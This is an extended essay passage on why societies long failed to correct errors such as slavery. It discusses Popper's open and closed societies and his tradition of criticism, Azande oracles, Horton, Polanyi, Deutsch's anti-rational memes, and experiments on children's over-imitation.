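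Slavery counts as an error on either account. Many societies did without mass slavery, and forced labor met the needs of owners, which weakens the defense that ancient states needed forced labor. Kitcher's test is especially damaging, because the people with the strongest complaint made it continually for 4,000 years. Masters knew about the complaint. They wrote laws on the return of runaways, hired men to catch them and put iron collars on those they got back, but hardly any masters saw the escapes as an argument against slavery.

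## Popper on closed societies and the tradition of criticism

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that people in many societies see their customs as part of nature rather than as something humans can judge and change. This offers an explanation of how masters could hear slaves' complaints for so long without counting them as reasons against slavery. If slavery seems natural, a slave's complaint may raise no deeper question for the master than a runaway horse does for a farmer.

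### Closed and open societies

Popper began by separating laws of nature from norms. A law of nature, such as one describing the path of the moon, has no exceptions, and a supposed law that is broken was never a law. A norm, such as the rule against stealing, would be pointless if nobody could break it. People enforce norms and can change them.

In what Popper called a *closed society*, people don't distinguish social rules from laws of nature. Someone who breaks a taboo suffers for it, just as someone who touches a fire does, and people see no difference between the harm done by neighbors and the harm done by nature. They often believe that gods enforce both kinds of rule. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus still wrote that if the sun left its path, the goddesses of Fate would find it.

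In a closed society, as Popper describes it, taboos settle almost everything. A member may need great courage to do the right thing but is rarely in doubt about what it is, so Popper thought such societies had hardly any moral problems. Their customs occasionally change, but he compared these changes to religious conversions because nobody proposes them as a way of making life better. He also compared a closed society to an organism. Kinship, shared work and shared dangers hold it together, and its members know one another by sight, touch and smell. Few of them try to leave their caste, much as the legs of a body never take over the role of the brain.

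An *open society* is one whose members face personal decisions about how to live. They keep many taboos, such as those about food and manners, but they know that humans can judge their rules and change them. Popper concluded that they are responsible for every norm they still tolerate once they know they can change it. He denied that norms are arbitrary just because people make them, since people also made mathematics and music, and it doesn't follow that one symphony is as good as another.

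Popper thought that Greek society began to open when the landowning families outgrew their land. They sent out colonies, which brought Greeks into contact with other peoples, and a class of traders and sailors grew up. A trader learns that foreigners keep different taboos, and that they break his without coming to harm. Popper believed that a closed society gives its members the security of a child in a family, and that losing this security produces what he called the *strain of civilization*. On his account, Sparta tried to escape the strain by keeping out foreign ideas, avoiding trade and enslaving its neighbors. He saw the totalitarian movements of his own time as another attempt to return to a closed society.

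If Popper is right, people in a closed society can be as intelligent as anyone and still fail to correct a moral error for centuries. They can notice that someone has broken a custom, but not that the custom itself is wrong, because they don't think customs can be wrong.

### Removing rulers without bloodshed

Plato asked who should rule, and Popper thought the question had misled political philosophers ever since, because whoever is chosen to rule may give power to someone else. The wisest man, once in power, may decide that the best man should rule instead. The best man may hand power to the majority, and the majority may vote for a tyrant. Popper preferred to ask how people can organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers don't do too much damage. His test is whether the ruled can remove a government without bloodshed, for example by voting it out. He called governments that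 pass this test democracies and the others tyrannies, but he didn't insist on those terms.

Popper argued that people can reverse a bad policy peacefully in a democracy, whereas under a tyrant they usually have to put up with it or revolt. He didn't claim that democracies choose better policies, and he allowed that a benevolent tyrant might choose wiser ones. He also favored small reforms because they make mistakes easier to correct. Any plan for a new society will contain mistakes that reformers have to find and fix one by one, so they may as well start with the society they have, where they at least know what the problems are.

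Popper's test does not cover errors that the voters share. Athenian citizens elected their generals every year and could dismiss them, but they never voted to abolish slavery, and enslaved people, who had the best reason to raise the matter, could not vote. Popper also warned that no institution works by itself. He compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good design and a good garrison. For example, a police force meant to protect people from blackmail may start blackmailing people itself. Whether it does depends largely on the attitudes its officers learned from their predecessors, which is why Popper became interested in tradition.

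### Handing down the habit of criticism

In the lecture "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", published in 1949, Popper spoke to an audience of rationalists, many of whom regarded tradition as an enemy. They wanted to judge everything for themselves instead of relying on the judgment of people who lived long ago. Popper pointed out that rationalists had taken this view for generations, so it was a tradition too.

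Popper's main example was the beginning of science in Greece. He thought myth-makers had tried to understand nature before the early Greek philosophers, who are commonly said to have been the first to try. When the myth-makers said that a storm meant Zeus was angry, they were offering an explanation, and one much easier to follow than the scientific account of a thunderstorm. Popper thought the philosophers' theories were at first just new myths, except that people now discussed them.

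Popper described this as adding a *second-order tradition* to a *first-order tradition*. The first-order tradition hands down a story, and the second-order tradition adds a request to think it over and come back with a better one. Someone who has to find fault with a myth about the planets has a reason to watch the planets, so on this view careful observation began as a way of criticizing stories. Stories that survive this criticism come to fit the facts better, although they began as inventions like any others.

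This helps with the puzzle about universal explainers. A child who learns from her elders corrects only her own guesses about what they are doing. In the second-order tradition, she is meant to correct the elders too. She can do this with the same brain, but only if she has grown up among people who expect it of her.

Popper also thought that science depends on tradition because it grows by altering earlier theories, so scientists need both the theories and the habit of altering them. Science would need tradition less if it only accumulated facts, since people who lost their books could start collecting again the next day. A scientist who started from nothing, he said, would get about as far as Adam and Eve.

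### Ionians and Pythagoreans

In "Back to the Presocratics" (1958) Popper compared two kinds of school. Most schools in most civilizations, he thought, have existed to keep a founder's doctrine pure. They expel any member who proposes something new as a heretic. The heretic usually agrees that novelty is bad and says he is restoring what the founder really meant. Doctrines in such a school do change, but only secretly, and no one can write the history of its ideas because its members attribute them all to the founder.

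Popper's Greek example was the brotherhood that Pythagoras founded in southern Italy, which had a secret doctrine and its own way of life. According to legend, a member, Hippasus, drowned at sea for revealing that certain square roots are irrational, meaning that no fraction equals them. Popper didn't vouch for the story but thought it was characteristic of the brotherhood's atmosphere.

By contrast, the philosophers of Ionia, on the coast of what is now Turkey, openly revised their teachers' ideas. Thales taught that the earth floats on water. His pupil and kinsman Anaximander presumably saw that the water would need something to rest on too. He proposed that the earth rests on nothing, and stays put because it is equally far from everything else and so has no reason to move one way rather than another. We have no record of a quarrel between them. Popper guessed that Thales had invited criticism,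 telling his pupils something like "Try to improve upon my teaching." The next Ionian, Anaximenes, went back to the idea of a support and held that the earth rests on air, which shows that open criticism can also replace a better idea with a worse one.

A later dispute shows more clearly how the Greeks used criticism. Parmenides argued that what is not cannot exist, so there is no empty space. The world is therefore completely full, and nothing has room to move. He concluded that all change is an illusion. The atomists accepted that his conclusion followed from his premise. But things plainly do move, so they inferred that the premise was false and that empty space exists. This led them to the theory that the world consists of small, unchanging particles moving in a void, which Popper thought dominated science until about 1900. They couldn't have reached it this way if Parmenides had kept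 his reasoning secret, or if they had simply dismissed him as a heretic.

### Why the habit is rare

Popper thought that people seldom try to create a tradition, and seldom succeed when they do. Traditions mostly grow as side effects of people's wish to know what to expect. Nobody can act sensibly without some idea of how others will respond, so people cling to whatever regularities they find, conform in order to seem predictable, and anxiously insist that others conform too. Whether a custom is good may matter less to them than that it exists. Popper explains the origin of taboos this way, and his account explains slow change without assuming that people were stupid. It also suggests that a habit of questioning customs will meet resistance almost everywhere, because it makes life less predictable.

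As far as Popper knew, people had invented the *tradition of criticism* only once. He thought the Greeks lost it after two or three centuries, perhaps because Aristotle taught them to expect certain knowledge, and that Galileo and others revived it in the Renaissance. He also thought it hard to move from place to place. When he left New Zealand, the head of its university had just given an excellent speech attacking the neglect of research there, but Popper doubted that it would do much good, since people can agree that they need a tradition and still not have it. While in New Zealand he had also bought an American recording of Mozart's *Requiem*. He called the result devastating because the conductor was obviously untouched by the tradition coming down from Mozart.

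A speech and a bad record are weak evidence that a tradition is hard to transplant. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a better account of the difficulty, which Jacobs compares with Popper's in *Tradition in a Free Society*. Polanyi held that much of what a scientist or a free citizen knows is *tacit*, meaning that they can act on it but can't put it fully into words. Newcomers have to learn it by working beside people who already have it, as apprentices do. His political example was the French revolutionaries, who adopted British doctrines of liberty without the practical art that had given the doctrines their meaning.

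If Polanyi is right, the habit of criticism should spread when people move but not when only books do. Japan's history fits this fairly well. After 1868 its government hired foreign teachers and sent students to European laboratories, and within about twenty years one of those students, Kitasato Shibasaburō, had grown the tetanus bacterium in pure culture in Berlin. So Popper was probably too pessimistic about transplanting the tradition. But Japan spent heavily to do it and could send students to places that already had it, which no Ice Age society could do.

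Popper's theory explains why a tradition of criticism would have trouble getting started, but not why no teacher like Thales succeeded in the previous ten thousand generations. He admitted that he couldn't explain originality. Deutsch later added that some ideas last by disabling their holders' ability to criticize them.

### The parts of a critical institution

Popper never listed what a *critical institution* must contain, but his examples suggest several parts. Such an institution needs sources of new ideas that don't all depend on one authority. A Greek philosopher who heard two incompatible accounts knew that at least one was wrong, but someone who has heard only one account gets no such warning. The institution also has to protect people who disagree. Anaximander apparently lost nothing by contradicting Thales, whereas pupils who expect the fate of Hippasus will keep their doubts to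 themselves.

People who disagree must also share some test, or they can only repeat themselves. The atomists and Parmenides both accepted that a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. Tests are harder to find in morals. Popper advised people to imagine the results of a moral rule in concrete detail, and he thought politics should aim at removing suffering, much as science aims at removing false theories. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, objects that picturing the results of a rule doesn't tell anyone which results are acceptable. He adds that relieving pain can be the most urgent thing to do without being the highest aim in life. These are good objections to a general theory of ethics, but they are weaker as a defence of slavery, where suffering is the main issue. However, a test of suffering works only if people count everyone's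 suffering, which masters did not do.

Criticism also achieves little if people have no means of acting on it. Gregory of Nyssa's congregation could hear a complete case against slavery and keep their slaves, because there was no institution that would take up his argument and change the law. The means of replacing what fails may be an election or a legislature in politics, and in science it is researchers' readiness to move to a better theory.

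Finally, people need a memory of past errors. The Ionians handed down old doctrines alongside new ones, with the names of the people who had proposed each. This is difficult without writing. In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt gave an example from Ghana. At the start of the twentieth century, the Gonja people told British officials that their founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of the kingdom's seven divisions. Two of the divisions later disappeared. Sixty years after the first account, the Gonja said that the founder had five sons. The story had changed to fit the present without anyone lying, and no one could have used it to find out that an earlier version was wrong.

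### The oracles of the Azande

The best-known study of a belief system without some of these parts is *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. In the late 1920s he lived among the Azande of central Africa, who blamed most misfortunes on witches. To identify the witch, they consulted a poison oracle. The operator gave a chicken a poison called *benge* and told the poison to kill the bird if, say, a certain neighbor was guilty. Then he gave the poison to a second chicken and reversed the instruction, so a guilty verdict was confirmed only if the second chicken survived.

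Sometimes both chickens died or both lived, so the oracle's two answers contradicted each other. The Azande noticed this but were not troubled. They could say that someone had gathered the wrong plant, that the poison was old, that the operator had broken a taboo, or that ghosts were angry. They could also say that a witch had interfered with the oracle, in which case its failure was further evidence of witchcraft.

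Evans-Pritchard insisted that the Azande were clever and keen experimenters. In a passage quoted in Horton's *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967), he described their beliefs as a web in which every strand depends on the others. He wrote that a Zande can't get out of this web because it is the only world he knows, and "he cannot think that his thought is wrong."

The Azande had more of the parts of a critical institution than this suggests. They had a test, and repeating it on a second chicken was a sensible precaution. They also tolerated a good deal of doubt, and many of them thought that most witch-doctors were frauds. Evans-Pritchard arranged for his servant Kamanga to train as a witch-doctor, then exposed the teacher, who had been pretending to draw objects out of patients' bodies. Kamanga was shaken for a day or two, but he finished his training and went on believing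 that other witch-doctors had real powers. The Azande doubted only particular doctors and particular batches of poison.

They had no rival account to turn to when theirs failed, and no common record. When a family believed a witch had killed one of its members, it took revenge by magic, and when a suitable person died, it concluded that the magic had worked. But that person's own family also blamed witchcraft for the death and set out to avenge it. If the families had compared notes, they would have seen that their stories couldn't all be true, but they never did because they kept their vengeance secret.

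### Polanyi and Horton on closed thought

Polanyi used the Azande in "The Stability of Beliefs" (1952) to explain how a system of ideas can survive any amount of contrary evidence. Believers meet objections one at a time and answer each by relying on the rest of the system, which seems stronger after each answer. They can always produce further explanations for awkward cases. A rival idea can't become established because it would need several supporting facts at once, and believers explain away each fact before the next arrives.

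Polanyi argued that scientists do the same. He said that the laws of nature failed every hour in his own laboratory, and that he put this down to experimental error. For decades chemists kept Svante Arrhenius's 1887 theory of how salts dissolve, although common salt didn't fit it. They called such cases "anomalies of strong electrolytes". Polanyi thought they were right to be patient, because a scientist who gave up a theory at every failed prediction would have no theories left.

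This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks the Azande simply reasoned badly. Polanyi also disagreed with Popper. He believed that people can criticize particular claims only from within a framework they have accepted on faith and, as Jacobs explains, that nobody can examine their own standards while using them. The chemists and the Azande both made excuses, but only the chemists published their anomalies under a name that marked them as unsolved, so that ambitious newcomers knew where to look, and rewarded those who explained them. In 1923 Peter Debye and Erich Hückel did so with a better theory, which other chemists took up.

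The anthropologist Robin Horton, who worked among the Kalabari of Nigeria, borrowed Popper's words "closed" and "open" but gave them a narrower meaning. He thought Popper had made them cover too much, including the growth of individualism and of status that people earn instead of inheriting. Plenty of societies have both and show no sign of developing science. For Horton, thought is closed when people have no developed awareness of alternatives to their theories. This makes the theories sacred and any challenge to them terrifying. It also leaves people with no reason to work out rules for choosing between theories. Horton thought logic and the theory of knowledge were poorly developed in traditional Africa for this reason.

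Horton didn't think Africans were less rational. Keita (2007), in *Horton Revisited*, contrasts his view with that of earlier anthropologists, who held that African and scientific thought were incommensurable. Horton saw both as attempts to explain and predict events using hidden causes, whether spirits or atoms. He described what happens when a diviner's remedy fails. The sick man decides that the diviner was a fraud or incompetent and goes to another, who names a different spirit. He rejects the first diagnosis, as a patient in London might, but still accepts the theory behind it.

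One of Horton's examples suggests that awareness of alternatives isn't enough. A missionary told an Ijo man to throw away his gods, and the man asked whether the missionary's God really wanted people to climb a tall palm tree and let go. He knew there was an alternative, and it frightened him. In *Tradition and Modernity Revisited* (1982), Horton accepted that traditional thinkers borrow and adapt ideas more than he had allowed, and he revised his account to distinguish traditional from modern thought by how people justify their beliefs and whether they compete. Traditional thinkers share a single framework and trust a belief because their ancestors handed it down, while modern thinkers expect knowledge to improve and form rival schools that try to outdo each other. This account is much closer to Popper's contrast between Pythagoreans and Ionians, and it fits the evidence better because it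 allows for a society whose ideas keep changing although nobody sets out to correct them.

### Whether Popper got the history right

Popper's picture of Greece was certainly too flattering. Athens, his model of an open society, executed Socrates. Thales left no writings, and Popper's account of his teaching is a guess that Popper introduced with the words "I like to think". The classicist G. S. Kirk attacked Popper's reading of the early philosophers in 1960, and Aguirre's *Karl Popper y los filósofos presocráticos* describes his remarks on them as always bold and original but not always rigorous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that critics also found mistakes in his work on Plato.

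His main claim, however, requires only that Greek thinkers openly contradicted one another, and they did. Heraclitus said that great learning had failed to teach Pythagoras and Xenophanes any sense, and Aristotle argued against Plato, who had taught him for twenty years. Popper also admitted that Athenian democracy rested on slavery, and he credited Alcidamas and others who spoke against it. But Alcidamas lived in a society about as critical as any in the ancient world, and his argument still had no effect, which counts against the hope that a tradition of criticism will correct moral errors as readily as theories about the earth.

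The claim that people invented the tradition of criticism only once is much harder to defend. Popper's former student Robin Fox, an anthropologist, points out in *Open Societies and Closed Minds* (2008) that Popper left out India and China. Confucius traveled from court to court with his ideas on government, and the Buddha taught that people are responsible for their own salvation in a society that assigned them a caste. Indian logicians and the followers of Mozi in China are better examples. The logicians wrote manuals that distinguished debate aimed at truth from debate aimed at winning. Mozi's followers attacked the Confucian saying that a gentleman follows and does not innovate, by pointing out that somebody had invented the bow, the cart and the boat and asking whether those inventors were not gentlemen. They also proposed tests for any doctrine, including whether it agreed with what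 people had seen and heard and whether it did any good in practice.

Fox replies on Popper's behalf that these were despotisms with some open features. The historian Geoffrey Lloyd, who spent decades comparing Greek and Chinese science, drew a different distinction. He found vigorous argument in both, but Greek thinkers more often tried to defeat a rival in front of an audience, while Chinese thinkers more often tried to persuade a ruler. A ruler can also stop argument, as the first emperor of Qin did in 213 BCE when he ordered the burning of books from the rival schools. So the tradition of criticism was fragile in China too, but it was not unique to Greece. For more than a quarter of a million years, no one is known to have criticized their doctrines openly. If people in several places then began to do so within a few centuries of one another, a lucky teacher in Ionia can't be the main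 cause. The main cause is probably something about cities, writing or trade, unless earlier debates left no trace.

Anthropologists also complained that Popper misunderstood tribal life. Fox studied under both Popper and the anthropologist Raymond Firth, who had worked among the Maori and found that they weighed costs and returns as sensibly as anyone. Bronislaw Malinowski had reported that Trobriand Islanders relied on practical knowledge when fishing in their lagoon and added magic only when fishing in the dangerous open sea. Paul Radin had collected examples of skeptics in societies that Popper would have called closed. The seasonal changes of government that Graeber and Wengrow describe are even stronger evidence against Popper's account.

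Popper himself said that there is no standard tribal way of life. Fox adds that Popper was describing kinds of society, not kinds of mind, and that "closed" and "open" are *ideal types*, simplified models that real societies match only in part. People in a closed society may be rational about means but never question ends. This is a fair defense of the concept, but an ideal type can't show how closed any particular society was. Nobody can say how many prehistoric bands were nearly closed, and Popper had no special evidence about them.

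Fox thinks that Popper's worst mistake was to equate "closed" with "tribal". Roger Sandall, another anthropologist who admires Popper, writes in *The Enemies of the Open Society Today* that Popper's "tribalism" covered everything from taboo and human sacrifice to papal infallibility. Fox observes that the great churches often tried to weaken loyalty to family and clan, and that Stalin's Soviet Union ran on bureaucracy. A society can therefore be large, literate and full of trained scientists and still be closed on a given subject. In 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics in favor of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin supported. Soviet biologists knew genetics and how to test it, and some had helped develop it. Their most famous colleague, Nikolai Vavilov, had died in prison in 1943, and genetics did not fully return to Soviet universities until the mid-1960s.

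## Deutsch's static societies and anti-rational memes

The Soviet ban on genetics, enforced by dismissals and arrests, lasted less than twenty years, while some prehistoric traditions lasted for thousands of years in societies without police. Deutsch (1994), in *The Evolution of Culture*, argues that force alone could never keep a society the same for so long, because an idea that people prefer is very hard to suppress once someone has thought of it. He thinks unchanging societies mostly prevent such ideas from occurring to anyone by damaging children's creativity. A revised version of the essay became chapter 15 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. Chapter 16 deals with a puzzle the theory raises, which is why creativity evolved at all in a species that hardly ever used it to invent anything.

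### How a meme survives

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* for an idea that affects its holders' behavior and can pass from person to person. No two people hold exactly the same version of an idea, so versions compete, and the one that most reliably leads its holders to pass it on will spread, whether or not it is good for them. Deutsch draws an analogy with an imaginary bird species whose population would be largest if every bird nested in April, when food is plentiful. Birds that nest in March get the best sites, so genes for nesting in March take over, and the population falls. A custom can likewise displace its rivals and leave everyone worse off.

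Unlike a gene, which has been copied once it is in the offspring, a meme still has to compete after it reaches a child's mind. The child tries out variations of it, perhaps thousands, and rejects most of them in imagination. She judges them by her own purposes, some of which nobody else has ever had. The version she acts on must then lead other people to acquire it. They can't look into her brain, so they have to infer the idea from what she says and does, and they may improve it. To last for centuries, a meme has to survive selection both within minds and between people in every generation without changing much, and Deutsch thinks only two sorts of idea can do this.

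### Rational and anti-rational memes

A *rational meme* lasts because people examine it and find it useful or true. Deutsch counts an idea as useful if anything about it makes people want to adopt it and pass it on, including beauty or moral rightness. People often prefer false ideas too, but different people prefer different ones, and their preferences change. A deep truth is more likely than a false idea to appeal to many people with different purposes over a long time.

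His example is Newtonian mechanics. Newton wrote in Latin and used his own mathematical notation. Later physicists taught his theory in other languages and with concepts he never had, such as Laplace's gravitational potential, and they now regard it as only a good approximation. Each generation of students has learned it at a different age and practiced on different problems. Only the knowledge has stayed the same, not any ritual or form of words, because people kept finding that they could use it.

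An *anti-rational meme* spreads by disabling its holders' ability to criticize it. The damage must be limited, since a person too confused to think could not raise children in the way needed to pass the meme on. Deutsch describes the damage as a finely tuned disorder that leaves a person unable to stop repeating the behavior that caused it. One of his examples is parents who have lost their faith but still send their children for religious instruction, because deviating would distress them most when it involves their own children. Another is a parent who answers a child's question about a rule with "because I say so". The child later gives her own children the same answer, which Deutsch points out is the full explanation of the rule.

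Anti-rational memes can evolve without anyone designing them. A story about a hobgoblin will last if frightening children with it makes them grow up to frighten their own children with it. Versions that exploit weaknesses of the human mind will last longest, so the story comes to embody accurate knowledge of those weaknesses, even though the hobgoblin doesn't exist and the storytellers know nothing about psychology.

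Deutsch thinks that a society can't stay unchanged if it has many rational memes, even harmless ones. Suppose people know that a certain fruit is poisonous and tell one another, since this could save lives. Because they understand the idea, someone may think of feeding the fruit to an enemy. Others may discover that a small dose is pleasant or treats an illness. Each new use changes the society and may lead to more changes. A taboo on the fruit would save the same lives without suggesting other uses for it. Deutsch therefore expects static societies to pass on most of their useful truths as rituals and taboos, which preserve the truths but prevent anyone from improving them.

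The example probably overstates how easily understanding one truth leads to understanding another. A notched stick from Border Cave in South Africa, about 24,000 years old, carries traces of what may be arrow poison, and San hunters in the region were still using poisoned arrows in the twentieth century. Finding this new use for a dangerous substance did not set off the chain of further changes that Deutsch describes.

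### How a static society stays static

Deutsch calls a society *static* if it changes too slowly for anyone to notice. Kings die and famines come, but people expect to end their lives with the same morals, tools and ways of making a living they started with. A *dynamic* society changes noticeably within a lifetime and still lasts. Deutsch thinks the modern West is the only known example.

Deutsch infers that hardly anyone in a static society thinks of improvements, because if they did, the society would not stay static. If someone thought of a way to grow food with slightly less effort, or a slightly kinder way to treat a child, she would tell her family and friends, since people there suffer as people do everywhere. If the idea helped, they would tell others. It would create new problems and opportunities, more people would have ideas, and within a few generations the society would be unrecognizable.

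Deutsch's argument shows that something prevented improvements from building on one another, but not that it did so by preventing people from thinking of them. Someone can have a good idea that dies with her because few people hear of it, or because her neighbors punish her for using it. Toolmakers in southern Africa certainly invented techniques that their descendants gave up.

On his account, every static society also has some equivalent of the Inquisition or a headmaster, but they only carry out a "mopping-up operation" against the few people whose creativity survived childhood. Children are the main target because an adult may have spread a heresy before anyone notices, and because a child's creativity is easier to disable. Deutsch thinks coercion disables it, meaning making children do things, or refrain from doing them, against their will. He says his argument doesn't depend on this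 view, which reflects a longstanding interest of his. He helped to found Taking Children Seriously, a movement that opposes coercing children.

A society in which nobody could think would not survive an unfamiliar problem, such as a new enemy. Deutsch says static societies therefore let a small class, usually rulers and sometimes clerics or scholars, keep a little creativity. Members of this class use some of their creativity to protect their own privileges, which helps keep the society static, but they may also have ideas that disrupt it. He claims that nearly all successful revolutions from inside static societies began with the ideas of privileged people, not the most oppressed.

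Deutsch admits that there has probably never been a completely static society. People can't reverse a change they don't notice, so customs keep drifting. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with the archaeological record, in which techniques come and go over thousands of years, but it also makes "static" a matter of degree. A slowly changing society might need only slightly more freedom to think, or slightly better luck, to change faster.

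### The Enlightenment and the present mixture

Deutsch uses "the Enlightenment" to mean the gradual replacement of anti-rational memes by rational ones. He guesses that the discoveries of Galileo and Newton made this process irreversible, because the older memes could not dislodge those discoveries. He thinks political reform followed changes in how people thought, and that legislators mattered less than the people who had the new ideas and those who first tried to live by them despite anger and ridicule.

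The history of abolition fits the second part of this fairly well, since the Germantown protesters objected to slavery more than a century before Parliament banned the slave trade. It fits the first part less well. Newton held shares in the South Sea Company, which shipped enslaved Africans to Spanish America, and Britain's slave trade grew enormously in the century after the *Principia*, which suggests that an idea that survives criticism in physics doesn't automatically make people critical of their morals.

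Deutsch would not be surprised by this, because he thinks the Enlightenment is nowhere near complete. He believes that rational memes dominate science and the conduct of politics, but that people still acquire much of the rest of their culture through anti-rational memes. Marriage is one of his examples. Most couples take on an obligation that will affect almost every later decision, but few try to adapt its terms to what they want. Many are unhappy with the result, divorce, and marry again on the same terms. He says much the same about employment and, more strongly, about raising children.

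Deutsch considers the mixture of rational and anti-rational memes unstable, because each kind interferes with the other. Someone whose religious faith and scientific habits are about equally strong will teach her children neither an exact copy of the faith nor ideas they are free to judge, so what she passes on changes haphazardly from one generation to the next. Overthrowing a tyrant has similar risks. The habits that tyranny depended on remain in people's minds and hamper the new institutions, which must keep improving to survive. If they fail, the old order may return, or something worse. Useful knowledge can also disappear along with the memes that carried it. Many moral principles, for example, were passed down as part of a religion, and people who give up the religion may have to discover for themselves why the principles were worth keeping. So Deutsch doesn't want people simply to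 throw out their anti-rational memes, and he thinks no single revolution could complete the Enlightenment.

Some societies are hard to place in Deutsch's division of history. The Times Higher Education reviewer of *The Beginning of Infinity* wondered where he would put medieval Islamic society. Deutsch describes ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence as brief enlightenments that ended. But scholars in the Islamic world revised Greek science for several centuries, about as long as the time from Galileo to the present, and in the eleventh century Ibn al-Haytham wrote a book of objections to Ptolemy. Most people there would have noticed little change in how they lived, so their society was probably static by Deutsch's definition. If so, a static society can support a tradition of criticism among its scholars for centuries.

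### Why creativity evolved

If static societies suppressed new ideas, it is hard to see how natural selection could have favored people who were good at having them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that human brains can't have evolved, as many people assume, because inventive individuals did better than others. If that were the reason, there would have been rapid progress as soon as people could think, since inventions make further inventions possible. Instead, improvements came so far apart that in a typical generation nobody benefited from any.

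Deutsch's solution is that people needed creativity to copy one another, because a learner has to guess what each action is for. An observer can describe any action in countless ways. When a woman turns toward the river, lifts a stone and strikes it, a child must work out whether the river matters, or the hand she uses, or the time of day. In *The Evolution of Creativity*, chapter 16 of the book, Deutsch says that apes avoid this problem because they already know the meaning of every action they can copy. They learn which actions tend to go together by a kind of statistics, without discovering how one step helps another. People, by contrast, can learn behavior that is completely new to them. For example, someone who has understood a lecture can explain its ideas without being able to repeat any of its sentences.

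On this theory, people with a little more creativity learned more of what their elders knew about fire, clothing and food, and left more descendants. Selection favored creativity because it helped people preserve their culture. People could have used the same capacity to transform their culture, but Deutsch thinks that by then memes had evolved to prevent this.

This ingenious answer explains how a very general ability could evolve long before anyone used most of it, but the order of events is a difficulty. Anti-rational memes as subtle as those Deutsch describes would need many generations of selection among slightly different versions, which requires accurate copying. Before such memes existed, creative children would have kept altering what they copied. Creativity and the customs that restrained it may have developed together from small beginnings, but archaeologists cannot date either.

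### What children copy

*Over-imitation*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 experiments on how closely children copy adults, beginning with one that Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten published in 2005. Horner and Whiten showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees tended to copy all the steps. When it was transparent and the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees left them out but the children still copied them, which psychologists call over-imitation.

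Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying useless steps. They trained 63 children aged three to five with eight familiar containers. For example, an adult tapped a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and the children got lavish praise for saying that the feather was silly. The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle, again adding a useless step, and left the room so that the child could try. Most of the children copied the useless step. On one of the three puzzles, their odds of doing so were 147 times those of children who had seen no demonstration, and on the other two they were about 22 and 5 times.

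The children were not just playing along with an experiment. When the researchers later told them it was over and asked them to check quickly, as a favor, whether the turtles were back in place, the children still copied the useless step about as often as before on two of the three puzzles. The researchers warned another 29 children that the adult might do something silly and told them not to copy it, but this made no measurable difference. Lyons, Young and Keil concluded that when children watch an adult deliberately handle a new object, they come to believe that everything the adult does to it is necessary.

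This supports Deutsch's view that copying is guesswork about purposes, as does a detail from one of the puzzles. The adult turned a metal basket by an awkward handle at the top, but 78 per cent of the children who copied this step after watching him found an easier way to turn it, so they were reproducing his result rather than his movements.

But the experiment also suggests a way of copying faithfully that Deutsch's theory leaves out. Nobody had frightened or forced these children, and the adult had even rewarded them for noticing his useless steps. They still copied one because they trusted him to have a reason. Children who trust their elders can preserve a useless custom without losing their creativity. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps even more faithfully than preschool children do, which weighs against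 a reply Deutsch might make, that such trust would fade as children grew up and thought for themselves. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box among the exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo and had a researcher pose as a visitor and open it. Most of the adults and children who watched copied every useless step, without knowing they were in an experiment.

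There is also some tension between Deutsch's claim that people can copy complex behavior only by understanding its purpose and his claim that anti-rational memes work better the less their holders understand them. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues for the second claim and against the first, on the grounds that someone who sees the intention behind an action copies its details less exactly. It mentions a three-year-old who, after a demonstration, twisted a useless pin 161 times. Deutsch's two claims are compatible if a child can guess what a ritual requires of her without knowing why anyone performs it, but a toolmaker needs to understand much more than that.

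Whether children everywhere over-imitate is less clear. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition*, expected children from a foraging tradition to over-imitate less, because their parents seldom teach them how to use objects. They compared 16 Bushman children with 16 children in Brisbane. Half of each group watched an adult open three boxes after a useless action, such as circling a stick on the lid. The Bushman children copied the useless action on 2.9 boxes on average and the Brisbane children on 2.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 62 Bushman children, ten worked out how to open all three boxes by hand before seeing a demonstration. All ten then switched to the adult's clumsier method, including the useless action.

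Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that the San communities in that study no longer lived as foragers and had been in contact with Western culture for decades. They instead studied the Aka, who hunt and gather in the rainforest of the Central African Republic, and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu. A local man opened a transparent box in six steps, four of them useless. The table shows how many of those who got the reward left out all the useless steps, with figures from similar British experiments.

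| Group | Left out the useless steps |
|---|---|
| British toddlers, nearly 2 | 67% |
| British toddlers, about 2½ | 50% |
| British children, about 3½ and about 5½ | 0% |
| Aka children, 4 to 7 | 60% |
| Ngandu children, 4 to 7 | 15% |
| Aka adults | 11% |

Only 15 Aka children got the reward, so the true figure for them could be anywhere from about a third to over four-fifths. Still, they were clearly less inclined than British children of their age to copy whatever an adult did. Berl and Hewlett suggest this is because the Aka treat one another as equals regardless of age, and they note that Western children also over-imitate less when watching someone no older than themselves. But nearly all the Aka adults copied useless steps, so people can apparently grow into faithful copying even in a society that gives children a great deal of freedom.

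### Forager childhoods

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch describes prehistoric childhood in much darker terms than before. He writes of "relentless, finely tuned oppression" that replaced any hope of progress with dread of new behavior, and says there can have been no morality except obedience and no identity except one's place in a hierarchy. He infers all this from the lack of progress and gives no evidence from foragers.

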